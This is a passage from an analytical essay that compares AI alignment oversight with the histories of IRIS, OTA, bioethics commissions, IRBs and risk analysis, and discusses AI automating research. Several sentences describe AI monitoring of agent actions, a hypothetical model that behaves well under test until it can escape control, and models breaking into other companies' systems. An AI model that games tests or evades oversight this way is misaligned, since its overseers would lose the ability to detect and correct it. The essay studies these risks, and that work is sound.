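The charge has a reasonable economic argument behind it. Large companies can afford lawyers, evaluators and delays more easily than small ones, so a costly rule may protect them from competitors. Anthropic has already let evaluators in, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a rival that has not. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Their support could mean that the danger is obvious even to competitors, but leading companies might also welcome a rule that keeps others from catching up.

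A company seeking protection from competitors would also be unlikely to want some parts of the plan. A power to block training would mainly affect the few companies near the frontier, including Anthropic. The waiting period would hurt the leading company most, because it would have the strongest model to use. A rule written to keep out newcomers would more likely require everyone who trains a model to buy an expensive licence.

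Under Carpenter and Moss's test, Sacks would have to show how the plan departs from the public interest to favour the industry. The plan's origin in a company is evidence of motive and opportunity, but companies can also propose good rules. Philip Morris hid its part in the campaign for stricter standards of proof, whereas Amodei published his plan under his own name, so opponents can dispute each part of it. Alignment researchers should not be the only people judging the plan, because a law requiring outside testing would create jobs for them, much as the benzene ruling did for risk analysts.

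Giving evaluators a legal right to be inside the company would answer Gyges's complaint that Anthropic can send METR away, but the most important detail to check is who would choose them. A developer that picked its own evaluator would have the same reason to prefer a lenient one as a drug company picking a review board. A regulator could instead assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on all developers, which would bring AI closer to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat.

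## What happened when governments withdrew their support?

If a regulator assigns the evaluators, the arrangement lasts only as long as politicians keep the regulator staffed and funded. American politicians have closed several expert bodies that their predecessors set up. In April 2026 the EPA ended the programme behind many of the world's limits on toxic chemicals.

The EPA created that programme, the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), in 1985 so that its offices would stop judging the same chemical differently. IRIS covered the first two of the Red Book's four steps, hazard identification and dose-response assessment. The offices that regulate air, water, waste and chemicals then estimated people's exposure and set limits. Congress never authorised IRIS by statute.

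At first the regulatory offices wrote the assessments and groups from across the agency reviewed them. In 1996 the EPA moved the work to its Office of Research and Development and added outside peer review and public comment. According to ProPublica, the agency kept IRIS apart from the people who write regulations to protect its science from industry influence. *EPA Moves to Dismantle the IRIS Centralized Chemical Risk Assessment*, by the lawyers Targ, Leopold and colleagues (2026), reports that IRIS figures were the usual starting point for cleaning up the country's most polluted sites, and that states and foreign regulators used them too.

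### Slowed by the White House

In 2004 OMB, the White House's budget office, began to coordinate other agencies' reviews of IRIS drafts. Some of those agencies, such as the Defense Department, had their own polluted sites to clean up. GAO's *Chemical Assessments* (2008) reports that the EPA sent 32 drafts to OMB in 2006 and 2007 and finished four. OMB treated the agencies' comments as internal documents, so the public could not see what a polluting agency had asked the EPA to change. OMB also ordered the EPA, without giving reasons, to stop five assessments of short-term exposure.

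In May 2009 the EPA took back control of the IRIS assessment process. Other agencies now had 45 days to comment on a draft, and their written comments became public. The EPA expected a typical assessment to take about two years, compared with six to eight under the old process. The National Academies criticized IRIS reports as long and unclear, though a later panel found "significant progress".

### The EPA's case for ending IRIS

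On April 27, 2026, the EPA's deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, returned the work to the regulatory offices. In his memo, Fotouhi (2026) told them to review past decisions that relied on IRIS, and encouraged states and other outside users to do the same. The old assessments stay online with a disclaimer.

His main scientific complaint is that IRIS stacked one cautious assumption on another. An assessor might take a dose that is safe for rats and divide it by 10 in case people are more sensitive, by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others, and by 10 once more because the data are poor. Each step is reasonable, but together they make the limit 1,000 times lower than the rat dose, and people will rarely need all three margins in full.

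Fotouhi's example is ethylene oxide, a gas that sterilises medical equipment. In 2016 the EPA concluded that its cancer risk was 30 times as great as previously estimated, according to an opinion article in Scientific American. Fotouhi cites critics who point out that the IRIS value is at least 10,000 times lower than the level that occurs naturally in the human body. The usual version of this comparison takes the concentration at which IRIS puts the extra lifetime risk of cancer at one in a million. If risk is proportional to dose, the natural level would carry a risk of:

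10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100

The IRIS figure implies that the body's own ethylene oxide gives cancer to about one person in 100. That would be surprising but not absurd, since about 40 people in 100 get cancer from all causes. Fotouhi also cites a March 2026 proposal in which the EPA describes a much smaller error. Two of IRIS's modelling choices may have made the value up to five times too strict. Even with the full correction, ethylene oxide would be about six times as dangerous as the EPA believed before 2016. An error of that size would justify revising this assessment but gives little reason to distrust more than 500 others.

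Fotouhi has a better argument about how IRIS fits the laws the EPA enforces. Someone has to choose which group of people to protect and which dose-response curve to assume at low doses, and these choices depend partly on each law's purpose. The EPA's pesticide office already makes these choices itself, using data that manufacturers must submit. The Red Book's committee had also rejected a central body for risk assessment. But it wanted to stop officials from adjusting the science to suit a decision, and the people who write a regulation will now also choose the assumptions behind it. In *Adios, IRIS*, Goldhaber expects the offices to gain flexibility but warns that they may bring back the inconsistency IRIS was meant to end.

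Other critics blame IRIS for not assessing exposure, which was the regulatory offices' job. Daren Bakst of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, told O’Neil (2026), in *‘FAKE NEWS’*, that IRIS often considered only hazard. A lion is hazardous, he said, but it poses little risk to zoo visitors while it is in a cage.

### Was it capture?

Chemical companies had wanted this for years. In 2011 their trade association, the American Chemistry Council, asked OMB to take more control of chemical assessments (Somberg, *Member Scholars Pen Letter to OMB on Attacks on EPA's IRIS*, 2011). In January 2025 the council organised a letter from more than 80 industry groups asking the EPA to stop basing regulations on IRIS (Inside Climate News, *Dismantling of EPA’s Scientific Research Arm Fulfills Key Chemical Industry Goal*). Republicans in Congress introduced bills to the same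 effect, but none came to a vote. Two months before the memo, the council's president said it was time to "eliminate IRIS once and for all" (Bloomberg Law, *Industry Group Seeks to End Use of Certain EPA Toxicity Values*, 2026).

Fotouhi had also been a lawyer for companies accused of pollution. ProPublica found that one former client, Medline, uses ethylene oxide. The EPA replied that he had met all his ethics obligations.

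So the industry acted, and policy shifted in its favour. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, critics must also show that the public interest required a different policy. Independent scientists had found real faults in IRIS, and an assessor who uses cautious defaults will overestimate risk more often than underestimate it, so a memo about excessive caution is not suspicious in itself. The EPA's treatment of PFNA, one of the long-lasting "forever chemicals", is harder to defend. IRIS scientists finished a report on it in April 2025, and a year later the agency was still refusing to publish it. If the EPA were concerned only about quality, it could have published the report and let other scientists criticise it.

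Former officials expect the memo to weaken protection. Robert Sussman, a lawyer who has worked for the EPA, chemical companies and environmental groups, told ProPublica that a company could now use it to challenge any permit based on an IRIS number. The Environmental Protection Network's *Former EPA Officials Warn EPA Directive Will Leave Communities Less Protected* (2026) warns that the regulatory offices may lack the experts to replace IRIS. The EPA correctly answers that existing limits remain binding and that changing one requires public consultation, but this does not help with decisions the agency has yet to make. Targ and colleagues note that the memo comes with no replacement figures, so a company negotiating a cleanup today can't be sure which number applies. Even firms that disliked IRIS may face higher costs if states start to set different limits.

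### Closing the research office

By then IRIS had lost most of its staff. In July 2025 the EPA announced layoffs at the Office of Research and Development, as part of a reorganisation that it said would save $748.8 million. Senators from both parties objected. Bloomberg Government's *Trump EPA Cuts and Layoffs Rejected by Senate Spending Panel* (2025) reports that the appropriations committee voted 26 to 2 for a bill to protect the office.

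In the spending law it eventually passed for 2026, Congress told the EPA to keep enough staff to meet its legal duties, which since 1980 have included a separate programme of "continuing, long-term environmental research and development". In NEHA's *Please Prevent EPA from Reprogramming Appropriated Funds* (2026), 86 organisations and individuals argued that these provisions made it illegal to close the agency's Office of Research and Development. The office's staff had fallen from about 1,500 to 132 in thirteen months. The EPA closed it anyway in March 2026 and moved the remaining staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Eliminated Office of Research and Development* (2026) notes that political appointees supervise a smaller replacement.

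The Society of Toxicology (2025) said it was disheartened by the loss of the office. The Society for Risk Analysis appears not to have taken a public position on either closure. Its rule would probably have let it comment on the memo, because the question of who should choose a risk assessment's assumptions is partly about method. Others spoke instead, as Bernard Goldstein had warned, and the most vocal were trade associations and former EPA staff.

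### An office with a law but no money

Even a statute might not have saved IRIS. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by law in 1972 to advise its members on science and technology. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans oversaw it, and its staff wrote about 750 reports. After Republicans won both houses in 1994 and promised to cut Congress's own spending, they stopped funding the OTA, which cost about $22 million a year. It closed in September 1995, although Congress never repealed the law that created it.

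Critics said the OTA's reports took too long and duplicated work available elsewhere. Bruce Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) describes how the office's staff had survived by staying neutral between the parties. Their neutrality earned the office wide respect, but few members of Congress needed it badly enough to fight for it. GAO began to write technology assessments in 2002 and set up a larger science team in 2019, so part of the OTA's work resumed at an agency that Congress uses every day.

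### Every president's own bioethicists

Bioethics commissions have lasted even less time. Congress set fixed terms for the two early ones, including the President's Commission of 1980 to 1983. Bill Clinton created a new commission by executive order in 1995, and it expired in 2001. George W. Bush replaced it with a council under the physician Leon Kass that discussed human enhancement and the goals of medicine, the kind of broad questions Callahan thought the field had dropped. In 2009 Barack Obama's staff dismissed the council a few months early because they wanted practical policy options instead of a philosophical discussion. Obama's own commission ended with his presidency in January 2017. As of late 2026, no president appears to have appointed another.

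HHS, the federal health department, also ended its advisory committee on human research protections on March 31, 2025. The department closed 75 of its 273 advisory committees that year, including this one, according to Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0*. Steinbrook (2025), in *Outrage of the Month*, which is highly critical of the cuts, reports that the department's office that oversees IRBs shrank to about ten people, when full staffing would be about 40. The office inspected few boards even before the cuts, so the effect on volunteers may be small, but boards now have fewer people to ask when a rule is unclear.

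The IRBs themselves carried on, because the law still requires their approval and universities or applicants pay for them.

### New names for the AI institutes

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes them as technical bodies that test advanced models but have no regulatory powers. In 2024 the British institute had about £100 million to spend until 2030, while the American one had $10 million and around a dozen staff. Neither had a statute of its own. The British institute is part of a government department, and the American one is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency.

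The British and American AI safety institutes both outlived the governments that created them, but with different names and narrower missions. Britain's Labour government, which took office in 2024, kept its institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 Donald Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, though it still tests models for cyber and biological risks. Politicians of most parties care about security and competition with China, so the changes probably helped the institutes survive. They also show how easily a minister can redirect a body whose mission is not set in law.

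The federal government has become more involved in AI since then, but its involvement is not much more secure. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to the best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and OpenAI limited a release at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, treats this as licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

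Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the government's reviews are any good, much as they couldn't see what agencies told OMB about IRIS. The next president could also cancel the framework in a day, as Trump did Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025.

### What helps a body survive?

British fertility regulation is a useful contrast. The licensing authority that Parliament created after Mary Warnock's inquiry gets most of its money from fees paid by clinics. In 2010 the government proposed to abolish it and divide its work between other regulators. Most people who answered the consultation objected, and ministers dropped the plan in 2013.

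| Body | Own statute? | Main source of money | Can the people it reviews proceed without it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | No | EPA budget | Yes | Ended in 2026 |
| OTA | Yes | Congress | It reviewed nobody | Unfunded since 1995 |
| Bioethics commissions since 1995 | No | Federal budget | They reviewed nobody | None since 2017 |
| IRBs | Required by law | Institutions and fees | No | Still operating |
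| British fertility authority | Yes | Clinics' fees | No | Survived a plan to abolish it |
| AI institutes | No | Government budgets | Usually | Renamed, with narrower missions |

Neither a statute nor a large number of users was enough to protect these bodies. The OTA had its own law, and the EPA's research office had one that required its work. Thousands of officials used IRIS, but they could not lobby for it as companies lobbied against it. Companies gained from every delay, because they can often keep using a chemical while the regulator has no figure for it. A fertility clinic, by contrast, can't open without a licence, so it has a reason to want a working regulator even if it resents the rules. Fees also make a body less dependent on the annual budget, though they create the same conflict of interest that commercial IRBs have.

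These are a handful of cases, and survival is a poor measure of worth, as the long and largely unmeasured record of IRBs shows.

Making a body's approval compulsory is risky because a government can then block the work by letting the body lapse. From 1975, American rules required an Ethics Advisory Board to review research on in vitro fertilisation before the government could fund it. The board found such research acceptable in principle in 1979, but the health department let the board lapse the next year and left the rule in place. The government then could not fund the research until Congress removed the requirement 13 years later. If a law required an official test before each AI release, a government could block every new model by leaving the testers' posts empty. Developers would then have a strong reason to lobby for more testers or for repeal.

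## Where does the comparison with alignment fail?

The speed of AI development is the most obvious of several reasons to doubt that lessons from bioethics and risk analysis apply to alignment. When Congress ended the 13-year block on federal money for in vitro fertilisation research in 1993, officials faced much the same questions about embryos as in 1979. AI developers replace their best models within months, so a committee that took a year to reach a decision might be judging a system that nobody used any more.

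### Solving a problem and judging other people's work

Members of an IRB judge trials that other people designed. Alignment researchers also judge models, but their main aim is to invent training methods that make a model reliably do what people intend. If the field can solve its own problem this way, it may not need much authority. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgments about which of two behaviours was better. Developers later used it to make chatbots more helpful, although no law or professional body required them to.

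Companies have less reason to adopt a safety method that makes a product worse. For example, Anthropic chose the more usable version of Claude Mythos 5, a choice it now considers a mistake. When a safety method makes a product worse, somebody has to decide whether companies must adopt it anyway.

Risk analysts also had to invent their methods, but having them didn't ensure that regulators acted on the results. A few months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had still not adjusted its priorities to reflect the *Reactor Safety Study*'s findings.

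### A few companies, a billion decisions

Federal officials oversee about 2,300 American IRBs, and their rules have to be simple enough for volunteers at a small hospital to apply. That is one reason ethics review turned into forms and checklists. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so evaluators can spend months at each company and assess it in detail.

The small number of AI companies also makes it harder to learn what works. Researchers measured how much review boards differ by sending one study to 66 of them, and the Gujarat trial needed enough factories to divide into groups at random. Researchers could learn little by randomly assigning auditors to five AI companies.

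Each company, however, has far more to review internally than any hospital does. Soni's Reuters story, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitoring system checks every action before the agent carries it out. That month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 21,000 in total. A second system reviews what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

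Anthropic therefore needs general rules for choosing those 50, and the rules could come to favour whatever is easiest to detect, just as federal inspectors of IRBs came to focus on missing minutes. Although there are few AI companies, they resemble the old system of thousands of sites in this respect.

### Learning from a disaster

The Tuskegee study and Three Mile Island led to reform because people could investigate them afterwards and change the rules. A severe enough AI failure might not allow that. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves and only computing power limits their progress. Anthropic warns that rare cases of misalignment could then compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". The company is least certain whether anyone could solve alignment in this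 scenario, and it wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development so that alignment research can keep up.

Risk analysis and bioethics both developed before their worst cases had happened. The Atomic Energy Commission hired Rasmussen before any reactor of the type he studied had melted its fuel, and the accident at Three Mile Island was far milder than the one the commission had imagined in 1957. AI companies have also changed after smaller failures. Two months after the Hugging Face break-in became public, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators work inside the companies. Both were under other pressures too, so the break-in may not have been decisive.

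Small failures are a useful warning of a large one only if they resemble it. Three Mile Island began with the kind of leak that risk analysts had already ranked as a major danger. A model that recognised tests and behaved well until it could escape control would give few such warnings. Bioethics is a poor guide to such a model because most of its legal reforms followed a scandal. Risk analysis is more helpful because its practitioners try to estimate how likely accidents are before they happen. But Rasmussen's team had records of how often pumps and valves failed, and alignment researchers have no data as good for the parts of a model.

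### Decades and months

The older fields changed over years or decades, while some measures of AI change within one year:

| Change | Period | Time |
|---|---|---|
| From Beecher's article to a law requiring IRBs | 1966–1974 | 8 years |
| From the Quinlan ruling to ethics committees in 60 percent of hospitals | 1976 to 1985 (Baker's date) or 1989 (a later account) | 9 or 13 years |
| From the *Reactor Safety Study* to a standard for such studies | 1975–2002 | 27 years |
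| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude led, from under 1 percent to 26 percent | February–August 2026 | 6 months |
| Doubling of the length of task that AI can reliably complete alone | As of mid-2026 | About 4 months |

According to METR's measurements, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every four months, down from about seven. Illinois passed its audit law in July 2026, and the first audits can start in January 2028, 18 months later. If the four-month rate continues, models will by then be able to handle tasks about 23 times as long as when the governor signed the law. At the older rate, the tasks would be about six times as long.

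Other measurements also show that progress has sped up, but they differ on how much. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the research group's AI capabilities index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024. It also finds that METR's task lengths began growing faster in October 2024, but by only 40 percent.

Institutions sometimes move faster than the table suggests. Congress passed the National Research Act within two years of the Tuskegee revelations, and METR needed only 11 weeks to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lessons about incentives also stay relevant much longer than methods of testing. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor has a reason to prefer a lenient one however fast its models improve, but a detailed technical standard like the one for reactors could be obsolete before a committee finished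 writing it.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The pace could rise further if AI systems do more of the research themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a way to track this, and that method produced the estimate of 26 percent. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was.

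The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" means Claude does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any of it.

An outsider should treat the estimate cautiously, because Claude was rating its own contribution. The estimate also measures who does the work, not how fast the work goes. If the 26 percent is a share of working time and Claude did that part instantly, the rest would still take 74 percent of the original time, so research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace, AI would also have to make people much faster at the work they still lead.

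That helps explain why Google DeepMind could automate some of its research without much effect on the overall pace. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and said that people remained involved even where AI was taking over parts of the work. But on November 29, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses that term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so he may have meant that AI was useful but had not yet sped up research overall. He may also have been describing a change since October.

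METR's study of Anthropic is better evidence because outsiders conducted it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, which alignment researchers often lack.

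AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, and may or may not be doing so at Google. If Google's October finding is typical, institutions have somewhat longer to adapt than Anthropic's figures suggest. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, so it would be unwise to count on that extra time.

### What would training be for?

Alignment research is becoming partly automated. The Next Web describes an experiment in which nine Claude agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap on a safety problem, after two human researchers had closed 23 percent in a week. Two people are a small comparison group, and agents do best when they can check their progress against a score. Still, the result raises doubts about building the field mainly by training more people.

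Most of the funding methods Muehlhauser found, such as fellowships and professorships, pay for people. If agents do much of the research, computing power and access to the best models may become scarcer than researchers, and AI companies control both. Charities may soon have to plan around how many agents they can run rather than how many fellows they can support. In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. The share was 12 percent for research that AI carried out itself. Both figures are conservative because Anthropic counted work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally. Safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so these shares don't measure total effort.

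Automation could also remove the work people learn from. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's employees normally start with tasks that someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken button, then get a goal and design their own approach. The most senior decide which problems are worth working on. If Claude does the early tasks, newcomers may never develop the judgment they need for the later ones.

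Models are improving at some of that judgment too. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web.

Expertise still seems to help. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, though the study can't show that expertise caused this, since experts may also choose different tasks. People from every major occupation completed coding tasks, so a programmer's credentials were not essential. Models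 have improved since April, but not enough to replace skilled staff everywhere. In November Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

An exam in alignment theory would be a weak credential if candidates could get the same answers from a model at work. A more useful exam would test which deliberate mistakes they can find in AI-written research. The best reason to keep human credentials, even when AI does most of the checking, is that someone has to be accountable for the conclusion, and a model can't lose its licence or pay damages.

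Automated checking also creates a new kind of dependence. An evaluator who uses Claude to assess Anthropic is relying on a tool made by the company under review. Using a competitor's model would avoid that problem, but the competitor has its own interest in the result, and models trained on similar data may miss the same faults.

### Two fields that antagonised their neighbours

Bioethics and risk analysis succeeded as institutions, whether or not they reduced harm, but cryonics and molecular nanotechnology did not. Cryonicists began freezing people in the 1960s but had preserved only about 250 by the time of Muehlhauser's report. In the mid-1980s, Eric Drexler and others began to promote molecular nanotechnology, the idea that tiny "assemblers" could build almost anything by bonding atoms together. When the US government put a national nanotechnology programme into law in 2003, it largely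 excluded Drexler and favoured more practical work in chemistry and materials science.

In Muehlhauser's account, both groups appealed to the public before doing much technical work, and were dismissive of the scientists closest to their subject. Those scientists resented the publicity, and some wrongly suspected it had brought in a lot of money. Cryobiologists, who study how cold affects living things, called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. Cryobiologists also changed the bylaws of their professional societies to keep cryonicists out, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Much of this comes from a history by a cryonicist, who may be biased.

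Muehlhauser concedes that doubts about feasibility might entirely explain why cryonics and molecular manufacturing stayed small. Nobody has revived a frozen person or built a general-purpose assembler. The historian W. Patrick McCray groups molecular manufacturing with space colonies as products of "technological enthusiasm", the confidence that technology offers practical solutions to social and economic problems (McCray (2012)). Scientists had good reason to be sceptical of such promises, even if advocates had made them politely.

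Bioethicists also annoyed many doctors, who thought medical ethics required medical expertise and perhaps nothing else, and who disliked the outsiders' caution about new treatments. Bioethicists prospered anyway because Congress, the courts and hospitals wanted their advice. Antagonising a neighbouring profession is probably most damaging to a field that has no other source of support.

Alignment began rather like the two failures. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the risk of advanced AI to a wide audience two years before machine-learning researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

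Much of the neighbouring field of machine learning has since come to take the risks of AI seriously. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected people in that field, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The technology that alignment researchers worried about also arrived, which gave them an advantage over cryonicists. By 2026 they could study models that had broken into other companies' computers.

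Alignment researchers have been less successful with AI ethics researchers, who still mostly work apart from them. Navaie's sample of ten papers suggests that alignment researchers also make public claims that outsiders have not checked. If a famous result failed to replicate after politicians had relied on it, sceptics would have a much stronger argument than Ng's joke about Mars.
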